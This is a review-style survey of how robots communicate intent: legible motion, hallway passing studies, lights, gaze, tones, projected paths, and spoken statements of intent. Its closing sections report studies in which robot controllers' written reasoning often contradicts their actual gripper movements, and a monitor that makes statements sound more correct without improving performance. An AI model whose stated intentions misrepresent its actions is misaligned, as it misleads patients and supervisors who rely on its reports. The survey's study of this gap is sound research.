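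Working beside a robot is harder than watching one on video. In 2015, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person collected ingredients from bins of the matching colour. Each participant worked with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable and "functional", meaning only that the arm reached the cup without hitting anything. The third of the four orders was the main test, because two cups stood close together and participants had not been told which one the robot would take.

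With legible motion, people identified the cup 33% sooner than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. On the first order, where the cups stood far apart, the two kinds of motion worked equally well. People were much slower with functional motion than with either, but the researchers had chosen its least legible paths, so this comparison shows how badly an ordinary planner can do rather than its average performance.

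The time saved did not clearly shorten the whole task. Fifteen people finished faster with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference in total time was not significant. In the recordings, some people guessed the cup early and then looked back at the robot to check. That hesitation might fade with practice, but the experiment could not test this because it had only one ambiguous order per condition.

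Twelve participants preferred the legible motion but did not feel safer with it than with predictable motion. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* cites other studies in which legible motion improved perceived safety, so the evidence is mixed. Even the erratic functional motion worried people less than Dragan and colleagues had expected. Participants mainly complained that they could not coordinate with it, and some thought the robot was choosing at random or playing tricks on them. The researchers suggest that the laboratory setting may have led people to overtrust the robot.

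Participants also tended to say that the legible motion was what they would have expected. To check this, the researchers asked 16 other people online to imagine the reach before watching both versions. These people did not have to work out the goal, and about 70% said the predictable motion matched their expectation better. People may call a movement natural because it helped them. A questionnaire given after a shared task is therefore a poor way to tell legibility and predictability apart.

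Dragan and colleagues concluded that legible motion suits tasks in which a person must react to the robot's goal, and that predictable motion may be better where people work close by but have nothing to coordinate.

### Passing a robot in a hallway

Corridors raise a different problem from tabletops because the observer is moving too. Goyal and colleagues built a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long from room dividers and asked 45 people, one at a time, to play factory inspectors. Each person walked back and forth, putting stickers on an easel at each end, while a slim wheeled robot, the Hello Robot Stretch 2, travelled the other way. A gong signalled when participants should set off, so that they met the robot head-on at every crossing.

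Each participant met five versions of the robot, in varying order:

- *Destination:* it moved so as to show which end of the hallway it was going to.
- *Fixed side:* it signalled a passing side, chosen at random before the trial.
- *Adaptive side:* it predicted which side the person would take and signalled the other.
- *Social Momentum:* it strengthened whichever passing side was emerging from the movements of both. This is an earlier method that Mavrogiannis helped develop.
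- *No legibility:* it only avoided collisions and headed for its destination.

The researchers measured how abruptly people changed speed or direction (their average acceleration) and gave them a questionnaire after each trial. They later added two unplanned measures. For the first, they calculated at each moment of an approach how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current velocity. The "conflict-resolution time" starts when this predicted gap reaches at least 0.8 m and stays there, and ends when the two pass. For the second, they estimated how much of the avoidance the robot did.

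| Robot's strategy | Competence (1–9) | Discomfort (1–9) | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No legibility | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

Showing the destination did not help. People accelerated most abruptly next to the robot that did this, significantly more than next to any of the three that signalled a side. They also found it more mentally and physically demanding than the two adaptive versions, and one person felt "about to bump into the robot each time". For this robot, the legible path and the predictable path were the same, straight down the middle.

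People moved more smoothly with all three side-signalling versions than with the robot that had no legibility term. The table shows how much earlier the encounters settled. At the participants' average walking speed of 1.11 m/s and the robot's top speed of 0.33 m/s, a person and the robot together cover about 2.3 m in 1.63 seconds and 0.4 m in 0.28 seconds.

People's ratings only partly matched the measurements. They judged the two adaptive versions significantly more competent than the other three. They had moved more smoothly beside the fixed-side robot than beside the one with no legibility term, but they rated it no better. Some said the fixed-side robot "didn't adapt to my walking style". The only significant differences in discomfort were that the adaptive-side robot scored lower than the fixed-side and destination robots.

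People also rated the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go", which was the item closest to the definition of legibility, but their ratings did not differ significantly. Perhaps they took "where" to mean the end of the hallway, which was obvious in every trial. Path irregularity, a measure of unnecessary turning, did not differ significantly, nor did ratings of effort or time pressure.

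It is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from people understanding the robot. Goyal and colleagues interpret a longer conflict-resolution time as a sign that the person recognised the passing side earlier. But the predicted gap also widens when the robot moves aside and the person does nothing, so some of the benefit would remain even if the person could not see the robot. The adaptive versions also gave way to the person's apparent preference, which is polite even if it does not communicate the robot's intent.

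The fixed-side robot provides the best evidence for signalling because its side was random. In 69% of all encounters, people and robots passed on the same, customary side. That share was 51% with the fixed-side robot, compared with 81% with the destination robot and 76% with the one that had no legibility term, yet encounters with the fixed-side robot settled sooner than with either of the others. Local custom therefore cannot explain the whole effect. Moving early to one side seems to help even when it is the less usual side, although the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the information in that movement and how much from the space it frees.

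### Distracted walkers

For the second study, Goyal and colleagues recruited 45 new participants, who walked the hallway while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They encountered only the adaptive-side robot, Social Momentum, and the robot with no legibility term. The researchers compared the results with data from the first study, so the two groups were different people tested under slightly different schedules.

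The distraction worked, at least moderately. Distracted participants rated the mental demand at 8.58 on a 21-point scale, compared with 4.14 for the undistracted group, and walked at 0.96 m/s instead of 1.11 m/s. The robot also had to change its speed more abruptly. Still, 91% of the participants answered every question correctly, which suggests they had attention to spare.

Participants' ratings no longer distinguished the robots, but the measurements did. People accelerated less abruptly beside Social Momentum than beside the robot with no legibility term, while the adaptive-side robot's smaller advantage was not significant. Encounters settled 2.35 seconds before the closest point with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds before it with the adaptive-side robot and 0.81 seconds before it with the robot that had no legibility term. All three differences were significant.

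Goyal and colleagues predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but they found about the same benefit in both groups. The formula does not require a larger benefit for distracted people either. In the corridor example, exaggeration raised belief by 0.09 at both values of λ. However, nobody estimated λ for the actual walkers, so the studies do not test that part of the model.

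The researchers suggest that distracted walkers may respond to movement at the edge of their vision without consciously interpreting it, which would explain why they reacted physically without this showing in their ratings. Being busy with a listening test may also have left them little attention for a questionnaire about robots, since their ratings varied less overall. Either way, a designer who relied only on ratings would have concluded that legible motion did not help them.

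In an exploratory analysis, the advantage of Social Momentum grew with walking speed. Among distracted people, it reduced acceleration by 0.12 m/s² at the 25th percentile of speed and by 0.25 m/s² at the 75th, compared with no legibility term. This fits the idea that fast walkers need earlier information, but the formal test for a combined effect of strategy, distraction and speed was not significant.

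These hallway results may not hold in hospitals and care homes. The participants were mostly students, with average ages of 22 and 24, and they met one slow robot at a time. Goyal and colleagues think the robot's low speed probably let people concentrate on the listening task without fear of a collision. A resident with a walking frame may see the robot move aside just as early but take longer to respond, and someone who never looks up needs a signal other than movement. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) compares body movement with lights, text and audio.

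### Learning to move legibly

Planners like these need a cost function and have to search for a path each time. Researchers have also trained neural networks to produce legible movements directly, either by rewarding legibility or by using examples scored with a legibility measure. They have not agreed on which measure to use for training. *Through the Clutter* (2024) cites a comparison of ten legibility frameworks in which one by Bodden and colleagues, not Dragan's, performed best.

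Most of these methods aim for the single most legible path. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) added a control that runs from −1 (ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (most legible). Their system uses two diffusion models, which are neural networks that learn to generate outputs by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. The first generates a path with the requested legibility, and the second turns that path into commands for the robot.

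To train the path model, the researchers generated many curves between a start and a goal, some bending away from the other object and some towards it. They scored each curve by how strongly its points, especially the early ones, favoured the true goal over the alternatives. They then ranked the curves and spread the ranks evenly between −1 and 1, so 0 marks the middle of the ranking, not necessarily a direct path.

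With the control set to 1, the method did about as well as Legibility Diffuser, an earlier diffusion method that produces only highly legible motion. In a simulated 3D task with two blocks, the researchers scored paths by how far they stayed from the wrong block. When the red block was the target, the new method scored 3.88, Legibility Diffuser 3.85 and an ordinary diffusion controller 3.05. All three reached the correct block every time. As the researchers turned the control up, the paths changed smoothly from ambiguous to legible.

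An adjustable level could help at the bedside, where the arm might make a wide, clear movement for a patient who has just woken up and a direct one when only the nurse is watching. In shared control, a similar movement can show the user which goal the robot has inferred, as in *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026). But Shi and colleagues tested their method only on simulated reaching tasks, without human participants. Their scores measure the geometry of the paths, and Dragan and Srinivasa had already found with their widest curves that a path can score well and still leave people unsure what the robot is doing.

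## Lights, gaze, sounds and projected paths

A curved path takes up floor space and shows nothing while the robot stands still. An explicit signal can indicate a turn before the wheels move, even in a corridor too narrow for a detour, but people have to notice the signal and know what it means.

By 2023 researchers had tried many ways of communicating a robot's intent. Of the 172 intents that Pascher and colleagues collected, 114 came from the robot itself, through its movements or through lamps, screens, speakers and projectors attached to it. Another 50 reached people through something they wore or held, usually an augmented-reality headset, and eight came from equipment in the surroundings, such as small displays on storage bins. In 105 cases the information appeared at the place it referred to or pointed towards it, as an arrow on the floor does. The other 67 used words, symbols or codes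 that people had to connect with a place themselves. Researchers tend to use whatever features their robot has, so these counts partly reflect which hardware was available.

### Lights

A light needs very little input. The software selects a state, such as "turning left" or "fault", and switches on the matching colour and rhythm. People can see it from far away, but they have to know what the colours and rhythms mean. Sunlight can wash it out, a trolley can hide it, and a colour-blind person may not be able to tell red from green.

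The placement of lights matters. Pascher and colleagues describe an experiment at an assembly workplace where a light bracelet on the robot's arm, close to the shared work area, was the most noticeable and least confusing of several light and movement signals. For delivery robots, *External Human-Machine Interface on Delivery Robots* (2021) reports that people rated two light strips well above one, at 5.7 against 2.5 for flashing lights and 5.6 against 4.0 for sweeping lights. These ratings measure preference, which may differ from how well people would understand the lights in a corridor.

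People can misunderstand a car-style turn signal on a robot. *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability* (Fernandez, John and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot study at the University of Texas in which 13 people walked towards a service robot fitted with one. Some thought the blinking side showed where the robot would go, while others thought it showed where they should go. If the robot blinks on its left, a person facing it sees the light on their right. Someone who takes the light as the robot's direction would step left to avoid it, but someone who takes it as an instruction would step right, into the robot's path. On a road, lane markings and driving lessons make the signal's meaning clear, but hallways have no equivalent.

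In the main experiment, 40 people each walked once down a hallway 17.5 m long and 1.85 m wide while the robot came the other way. The robot always moved to its left, the side most people chose by default, and waited until it was 2.75 m away. Anyone who had not acted on the signal by then was almost sure to be in its way. For half of the participants, the robot had already changed lanes once at the far end of the hallway, without anyone pointing this out. The averages that Fernandez and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of conflicts, meaning that someone had to stop or swerve:

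| | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| No light | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Blinking light | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The light alone made no significant difference, but after people had seen it blink once during a lane change, it prevented most conflicts. A single demonstration takes little effort, but the person must be looking, and the robot needs room to change lanes before they meet, so a visitor who comes round a corner would not see one. The participants were aged 18 to 38 and came from a university, so it is unclear whether a patient with memory problems would learn as fast.

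### Heads and eyes

People should not need to be taught what it means when a robot turns its head towards its next path, because they already read each other this way. The same laboratory first tested this idea on people. In *Unclogging Our Arteries*, Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) had two researchers walk towards pedestrians in a busy student building while looking either where they were going or to the opposite side. The researcher and pedestrian collided, brushed past each other or had to shift aside in 30% of the 43 encounters in which the researcher looked where she was going, and in 49% of the 73 in which she looked to the opposite side.

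The researchers then mounted a monitor with an animated head on a robot. The head turned 16.5 degrees towards the lane the robot was about to take. Eight of the 16 people who met this robot came into conflict with it, compared with all 11 who met a robot with a blinking light and had seen no demonstration.

Both groups had very little time to respond to the signal. It began at 4 m, compared with 7 m in the earlier experiment, because the new robot was worse at detecting people's legs. If the robot drove at 0.75 m/s, as the earlier one did, and people walked at about 1.1 m/s, people had roughly 0.7 seconds between the start of the signal and the robot's lane change. The head took 1.5 seconds to finish turning. An earlier signal might have helped more people, although in the earlier experiment the light failed without a demonstration even when it started at 7 m.

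Viewers often misjudge where a face on a flat surface is looking, a problem known as the Mona Lisa effect, and the eyes of this robot's on-screen face did not move. People behind the robot cannot see the face, and not everyone else notices it. It took a participant asking "What face?" for the researchers to discover a software failure that had spoiled the data of eight early participants, including that one.

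*Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) summarises two other experiments. In one, people felt more comfortable passing a robot with indicator lights than one with a gaze cue. In the other, they preferred a robot that kept eye contact to one that looked towards its goal. These results do not directly contradict Hart and colleagues, because comfort is a different measure from avoiding a conflict. They do suggest that looking at a person may reassure them, while looking aside shows them where the robot is going. A robot with one head cannot do both at once, but it could do one and then the other if it started early enough.

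### Sounds and vibrations

Unlike the visual signals, a sound can reach someone who is looking the other way. The robot plays a tone when an event occurs or throughout a certain state. People can tell that something is near and roughly which side it is on, but they must learn what each tone means. Tones can be hard to make out in a hospital because there are many other beeps, corridors echo, and many older patients hear poorly. Kassem and Saad warned that the sounds can also disturb patients who have nothing to do with the robot.

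Simple tones are better at getting attention than at showing direction. *Seeing Thru Walls* cites work in which plain on-off sounds and lights conveyed different levels of urgency, which can affect how fast people respond, but did not show where the robot was going. A robot could therefore sound a tone just before it shows an arrow or turns its head. Pascher and colleagues found little evidence on when a robot needs to get someone's attention first, so designers have to test this themselves.

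Vibration works without sight or hearing. In one study from their review, a vibrating bracelet conveyed a robot's avoidance movement better than legible motion alone, reduced people's effort and increased their trust. But someone has to hand out the bracelet, charge it and explain it. A nurse or a long-term patient might wear one, but a visitor staying half an hour probably won't.

Touch and movement can also replace sound in signals for deaf people. Besides the robot that bumps into its owner, the review includes one that leads people with hearing loss to the source of a sound. Its head movements were better than a flashing light strip at getting people to follow, and its designers thought them easier to interpret.

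### Screens, projected paths and headsets

A screen can show the robot's next action as a word or symbol, but the person needs to know the language or symbol, be close enough to read it and be on the same side of the robot as the screen. Someone with poor sight or dementia may be unable to use it. Even a clear display may not change what people do. In another experiment from the review, displays on three bins showed which bin a robot would reach into next, but they did not significantly reduce how often the person and the robot got in each other's way.

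A projector shows more of the robot's plan by drawing the planned path on the floor where the robot will drive, so people have less to decode. Pascher and colleagues report that when a robotic forklift projected its path, people chose safer routes and could come closer without triggering its safety stop. *Hey Robot, Which Way Are You Going?* (Hetherington, Croft and Van der Loos, 2021) compared projected arrows with flashing lights in videos shown to 229 people online. The arrows were easier to understand and more socially acceptable.

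*Mirror Skin* (2025) lists lighting and blocked views among the limits of projection. In a hospital, sunlight and polished floors can make a projected path hard to see, and trolleys and people's legs can block it. The projection must also keep up with the robot's planner. If the planner changes the route and the arrow lags by a second, people see a path that the robot has already abandoned. *Mirror Skin* proposes using the robot's surface as a detailed display instead, which could suit a robot that is about to touch someone.

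An augmented-reality headset receives the robot's position and plan wirelessly and draws them into the wearer's view. It can show a robot behind a wall, or the planned route of an arm as a row of small spheres in the air. In an experiment with these spheres, people completed the task better and felt safer. The wearer has to learn the symbols, and the headset must track the room accurately or the path appears in the wrong place. The biggest limitation in a hospital is that only the wearer sees the display, so a headset could help a technician or therapist who works with the robot every day, but not people passing by.

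### Backing off at a doorway

A robot that stops at a doorway could be waiting, broken or about to enter. Rolling back a little shows that a person can go first. Kassem and Saad classify this "back-off" as an implicit cue, although it resembles an explicit signal because the robot's task does not require it to reverse.

In the video study for *Back-off* (Reinhardt, Prasch and Bengler, 2021), 167 people compared four movements and found the back-off the most legible. Another 78 people then met a real robot at a bottleneck. A short back-off let people pass more efficiently than a robot that stopped and waited, but this advantage appeared on the second encounter. By the third, every version delayed people very little. A visitor who meets the robot once may therefore benefit less than the video study suggests.

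In *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction*, Hetherington, Lee and colleagues (2021) showed 102 online participants five ways a robot could yield at a doorway. The robot stopped abruptly, slowed before stopping, reversed by 10 cm, turned away, or swivelled twice towards the door like someone waving a person through. Participants understood the reversing robot 85% of the time and rated it highest overall. They understood the abrupt stop and the swivel 75% of the time, and were nearly as confident about the swivel as about the reversal.

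Someone who misread these signals would only have waited, which is awkward but harmless. Walking into a doorway that the robot is about to enter is more dangerous, but the experiment could not measure that mistake. The robot yielded in every test video, so a person who always answered "me first" would have scored 100%.

A robot needs free space behind it to reverse, and another person may be standing there. Reinhardt and Bengler (2021) also argue in *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots* that the movement people expect depends on the robot's size and their viewpoint. A person may easily see a small robot move back ten centimetres from the side, but be unable to see a tall robot do the same from the front.

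### Comparing the channels

Most experiments test one or two signals on one robot, which makes the methods hard to rank. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) put four channels on the same robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot. In an online study, 210 people each watched ten short videos in which Spot came to a crosswalk, turned, passed someone or started moving. After each video, they chose what Spot would do next from six options and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

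| Signal | Correct predictions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 14% | 4.7 |
| Body movement (leaning, crouching, limb gestures) | about 44% | 4.2 |
| Lights | about 58% | not significantly different from no signal |
| Speech | about 82% | above 5.5 |
| Text | about 88% | above 5.5 |

Speech and text scored high partly because of how the test was designed. The robot displayed or announced phrases such as "TURNING LEFT", and one possible answer was "Turn Left". The researchers had also enlarged the display in the videos. In a real corridor, people would have to be near enough to read it.

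The confidence ratings are more worrying. Without a signal, people did no better than chance (17%), yet rated their confidence above the middle of the scale. Body movement tripled their accuracy but made them slightly less confident. Two explicit signals with the same meaning raised confidence to 6.1 without improving accuracy. When two signals contradicted each other, confidence fell more if one was body movement than if both were explicit. The differences in trust were not significant.

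*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel et al., 2026) tested whether results from videos hold when the robot is in the room. The wheeled industrial robot communicated either through its built-in light strip or through NAO, a small humanoid sitting on top that turned its head, gestured and spoke. The analysis covered 97 people who watched videos online and 139 visitors to the Deutsches Museum in Munich, who watched the real robot in groups of 5 to 30. In the museum, an operator controlled the robot by hand.

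| Message | Light strip | Correct | NAO | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants attention | White pulse | 39% | Wave and speech | 85% |
| Will turn | Yellow sweep | 33% | Head turn, pointing and speech | 77% |
| Has a fault | Red pulse | 77% | Gestures and speech | 91% |

NAO did better on all three messages, but the lights came much closer on faults because people already associate red with trouble. When an obstacle blocked the robot, 77% of people recognised an error from the red light, compared with 54% from NAO's gestures and speech and 28% from its gestures alone. This comparison favours the light because people did not have to name the obstacle, which a red pulse cannot identify. It is also unclear from the overall result how much of NAO's advantage came from its head, its arms or its voice.

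People interpreted the messages much less accurately in the museum than in the online videos, with average scores of 0.35 and 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Museum visitors also found the messages harder to understand, with an average ease rating of 2.95 compared with 3.33 online. Scores fell most for the light strip, although people recognised its green "normal operation" signal about equally well in both settings. Schreiter and colleagues suggest noise, distractions and different viewing angles as causes.

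The overall scores are lower than a simple average of the results for individual messages, so they are better for comparing the two settings than for estimating how many people would understand a robot. The two audiences also differed in more than the medium, since museum visitors watched in groups. The organisers had screened off the area and played a sound at the start of each message, so visitors knew to watch. A corridor has no such screens or sound cues, so the results from Cohen and colleagues probably overstate how well a robot's lights and text would work there.

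### A common vocabulary or a signal for each robot

A shared code would let people apply what they learn from one robot to others. Fernandez and colleagues found that one demonstration was enough to teach people a robot's signal, but the lesson applied only to that robot. If the next robot uses a blinking light to mean "go this way", the earlier lesson would mislead them. Red already works as a fault signal on unfamiliar machines. QNX, which sells safety-certified software for vehicle displays, argues for universal cues such as "STOP", "Yielding" and "Turning", and for treating them as safety equipment. QNX has a commercial interest in this, but its observation that robots lack a shared visual language fits the experiments.

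However, a familiar convention can fail when a robot uses it. Only a third of people understood the yellow sweep, which came from road vehicles. Robots also have very different bodies, so a rule that required a head turn would exclude most delivery robots, and one that required a light strip would leave out NAO's pointing, which was much clearer. Words work only for people who know the language. Kassem and Saad want universal guidelines for socially assistive robots, but they also say that implicit cues may need adapting to different cultures. A detailed standard written now would rest mostly on evidence from videos and from young or middle-aged adults.

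The case for a common code is strongest for signals with no natural meaning, such as colours and tones. Nobody can work out from a white pulse that a robot is requesting attention, so manufacturers might as well agree on one meaning. An arrow on the floor or a pointing arm conveys its meaning through its direction, so its form can vary with the robot. This matches the advice of Schreiter and colleagues to use simple lights for the robot's status and several channels together for its next movement. A standard could fix a few messages (fault, about to move, giving way) and require each to reach at least two senses, while leaving the choice of hardware to the manufacturer.

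### One robot in a hospital corridor

A linen robot driving at 0.8 m/s along a corridor 2.5 m wide might have to make its intent clear to a deaf visitor, a blind patient and a nurse in a hurry, without being able to reliably tell them apart. It would therefore give everyone the same signals and always pull over to the right-hand wall, stop, and let the person pass.

If someone walks towards the robot at 1.2 m/s and both keep moving, they will meet 4 seconds after they are 8 m apart. If the robot instead starts to pull over at 8 m and stops when the gap is 5 m, the person has about 5.7 seconds from the 8 m point before reaching it. Someone who takes 2 seconds to understand the situation and 1.5 seconds to steer a walking frame aside still has about 2 seconds left.

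- *The deaf visitor* sees a strip of light on the floor, as wide as the robot and running from its wheels to the place where it will stop. A loose arrow could look like an instruction to the visitor, as the turn signal did in Texas. A lamp on the robot repeats the message in case sunlight hides the strip. If the visitor is walking ahead with their back to the robot, the strip extends past their feet. The robot stays behind until they turn or make room.
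- *The blind patient* hears a soft, repeated tone while the robot moves and a different one once it has stopped. Silence would be a poor signal for "stopped", because it could also mean that the robot has left. The tone comes from the robot itself, so the patient can hear which side to avoid, and it continues until they have passed. A staff member lets the patient hear both tones on the day they arrive. The robot can add a short sentence, but the tones must work without it.
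- *The nurse* may not look at the lamp or listen to the tone. Because the robot moves to the wall early, she can still see from the corner of her eye which side of the corridor is clear. If she is pushing an emergency bed, the robot reverses into the nearest recess after checking that nobody is behind it.

These needs conflict because the tone that protects the blind patient can wake people in the rooms along the corridor. The robot therefore plays it only when someone is within 8 m, and at night it plays the tone more quietly and drives more slowly. At the ward entrance, the robot pulls over and stops on every trip, even when nobody is in its way. This gives arriving visitors who can see it the kind of demonstration that made the light useful in Texas.

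In *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), people with mobility disabilities said that voice announcements would help on pavements, but nine doubted that a robot could navigate around them, because mobility aids move differently from people on foot. Several said they would be reassured if the robot showed that it had recognised this difference. The linen robot can show this by stopping earlier for a wheelchair and leaving a visibly wider gap, which is more useful than a symbol on a screen.

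Fernandez, Hart, Cohen, Schreiter and their colleagues report no separate results for deaf or blind people, so the hospital would have to test the design with both groups before relying on it. Some patients will miss every signal because they are both deaf and blind, asleep in a wheelchair or too confused to respond. The robot cannot detect whether anyone has understood the strip or the tone, so it stays at the wall until the person has passed.

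## Spoken statements of intent and whether they match the action

Before a bedside robot moves its arm, it can say, "You asked for water, so I'm going to bring you the cup. Please keep your hands on the blanket." The patient then knows the goal, the reason and what she should do, and she can still refuse. She could not learn the reason from a curved path or a light strip.

A robot's spoken statement of intent can be clear and polite but still false, because the software produces it separately from the movement. The robot's path is part of the movement, so a person watching it sees what the robot is actually doing.

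### How CoRI turns a planned path into speech

Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues (2025), in *CoRI*, describe software that writes such statements for robots that touch people. It starts with a camera image of the person and the robot's planned path, which is a list of points with a time, position, gripper state, speed and contact force for each. It then works in five steps:

1. It finds the person's joints and facial landmarks in the image, marks them, and blurs the face for privacy.
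2. It cuts the path into segments wherever the gripper opens or closes, contact force starts or stops, or the arm pauses for more than two seconds. A pause may mean that the robot is waiting for the person to do something, such as take a bite.
3. It draws each segment on a faded copy of the image. A red square marks the start and a blue square the end, brighter green dots mean faster movement, and the colour of the connecting line shows the force.
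4. A vision-language model (a neural network that can answer questions about pictures) describes the scene and any tool in the gripper. It then answers simple questions about each segment, such as where the robot will apply force, and infers the overall goal and what the person needs to do.
5. A language model turns these notes into one plain sentence per segment, without numbers, and the robot speaks it.

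The robot finishes its first sentence before it moves. After that, the arm does not pause for speech, and each movement starts halfway through the sentence that announces it. A request at the end of a sentence, such as "please open your mouth", would therefore come when the spoon is already on its way. It would be safer to put the request first or have the arm wait.

Sixteen people aged 18 to 49 tried the system in three tasks. A Stretch 3 mobile robot wiped their forearm with a dry washcloth and moved a clipper with a harmless plastic head along their arm. A tabletop xArm 7 brought them a spoonful of food. Each task had two paths, and each person experienced both with CoRI, with silence, and with a scripted sentence of the form "I'm moving towards your elbow".

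People rated their understanding of what the robot was going to do close to the maximum on a seven-point scale with CoRI, and significantly lower with the script or silence. CoRI also scored higher than the script on every question about the communication itself, most clearly on whether the robot conveyed its intention and what the person should do. But the script was a weak baseline, because it never mentioned a goal or asked for anything. All of these are self-ratings, so they do not show whether people could predict what the robot would do.

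Wang and colleagues also checked whether CoRI's sentences were true. They wrote a full description of each segment based on the actual plan, then used a language model to estimate the probability that CoRI's sentence followed from that description.

| Statements | Bathing | Shaving | Feeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRI | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Scripted sentence | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Summary of the true description | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

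CoRI scored close to the summaries, which had the advantage of being based on the right answer. The score drops for false content but not for missing content, so a vague sentence could also score well.

The researchers did not measure perceived safety, comfort or trust, and they leave other tasks, such as dressing and handing over objects, to future work. CoRI also needs a complete path in advance. It cannot yet work with controllers that choose movements moment by moment, partly because the language models respond too slowly.

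CoRI may also state the wrong goal. It takes the speed, force and position from the plan, but infers the goal from the picture and the path, because its designers wanted it to work without being told the task. These inferences were nearly always right in the experiment, but on a hospital ward, an arm that lifts a cup to offer a drink may start the same way as one that lifts it to clear the table. A picture also can't show that a nurse set the robot to offer water every two hours. A robot that has a record of its task and who requested it should use that record instead of guessing.

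### Where the words come from

If a patient asks a robot arm for water and it is about to pick up her eyeglasses by mistake, what she hears depends on how the software produces the spoken sentence.

- *It reads the sentence from the plan the arm will carry out.* The plan lists the glasses as the target, so the robot says, "I'm going to pick up your glasses." The patient can object before the arm moves.
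- *A learned controller writes the sentence and then moves the arm.* It writes "pick up the cup", which fits the request. But it computes the movement from the camera images and its training as well as from that text, and these can lead the gripper to the glasses.
- *A separate language model composes the sentence.* The model receives the request and perhaps a camera image, and it produces "I'm bringing you your water." It would produce the same sentence whatever the arm was about to do.

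Only the first sentence reveals the mistake, and it won't always do so. If the vision software has labelled the glasses as a cup, the plan will contain the same error and the robot will announce a cup. The other two sentences sound right because they repeat what the patient wanted. More fluent language could make this worse. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of robots that use language models, warns that these models often increase overtrust, and that personalisation and human-likeness make people more willing to trust a robot.

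When the robot has an explicit plan, the remaining problem is what to mention first. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) describes a user study based on a warehouse operator who meets a robot in a corridor and asks what it is doing. In each of 12 scenarios on a screen, the robot planned to collect two objects and leave through one of the doors. It described its steps in order, in reverse order, or starting with the most informative one. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) gives the rule for the informative order:

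best statement = the o that maximises log P(plan, beliefs | o)

Here P is the robot's estimate of the probability that a listener will infer its actual plan and beliefs after hearing statement o. This resembles the legibility formula, with sentences in place of movements. If every possible plan starts with entering the corridor, announcing that step doesn't help the operator distinguish between them, while "I'll take the red box" rules out most of the alternatives. Participants worked out the robot's intention much faster with this order. The scenarios were simple and the robot's plan was certain, but robots that work among people rarely have certain plans.

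### Controllers that write before they move

Many newer robots have no plan of this kind to read. Their learned controllers are often vision-language-action models, which work from camera images and a written instruction. Some of these models, before acting, write a few sentences about the scene and the next step. This technique, called embodied chain-of-thought, can improve performance, and the resulting text looks like a ready-made statement of intent.

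In *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, Google DeepMind's September 2025 announcement, Parada (2025) wrote that the model "thinks before taking action and shows its process", which makes its decisions more transparent. For a robot sorting laundry, the written thoughts go from the rule (white clothes in the white bin) to the next step (pick up the red sweater) to a detail of the movement (pull the sweater closer first). Google DeepMind also says on a product page that the robot can explain its approach while it acts. The announcement reports scores for spatial reasoning and safety, but no test of whether the movements follow from the written thoughts.

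Researchers running such tests on other models have found large gaps between stated plans and actions. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that correctly wrote that it needed to pick up the soup, then grasped the cream cheese. On familiar tasks its written plans were always correct, so the failures came from the movements. The paper calls this mismatch between a written plan and its physical outcome the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap".

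In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared a robot's stated intentions with its gripper movements. The controller, DeepThinkVLA, wrote new text before each burst of ten movement steps in a simulated household. About 81% of these texts stated an intention to grasp or release something. Of those cases, the gripper then moved as stated in 9.0%, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved 2 mm or less in 76.1%.

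Many of the cases without movement are probably harmless, because a controller may generate text about grasping a pot while the arm is still approaching it or when the gripper is already closed. Cases where the gripper did the opposite of what the text described are harder to excuse. When the text mentioned releasing an object, the gripper closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%. If a care robot read such text aloud, a patient could hear "I'm letting go of the cup" as the grip tightened.

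The researchers then replaced the text to see whether it affected the robot's behavior. Over 100 simulated episodes, the robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with corrected text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. Reversing the stated action, so that "grasp" became "release", also gave 91%. None of these differences was significant, although 100 episodes are too few to rule out an effect of up to about ten percentage points. The text did have some influence, since the gripper commands changed in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the edited steps, but the changes had no clear relation to what the new words meant.

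Correcting a robot's stated reasoning is a doubtful safety measure, because it can give a supervisor more reason to trust the robot without making it better at its task. Karnik and colleagues built a monitor that detects reasoning likely to go wrong and steers the controller towards better wording. With the monitor, 90% of the robot's statements about whether it was holding something were correct, up from 69%, as scored by another AI model. Task success stayed at about 78% to 79% over 1,509 episodes.

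### Text that matches the movement without causing it

The same monitor had a different effect on Alpamayo 1.5, a model that drives simulated cars. In difficult scenes, the monitor more than doubled the number of statements about braking, and the total slowing that followed those statements nearly tripled. The collision rate in those scenes fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Written reasoning can therefore influence movement in some models.

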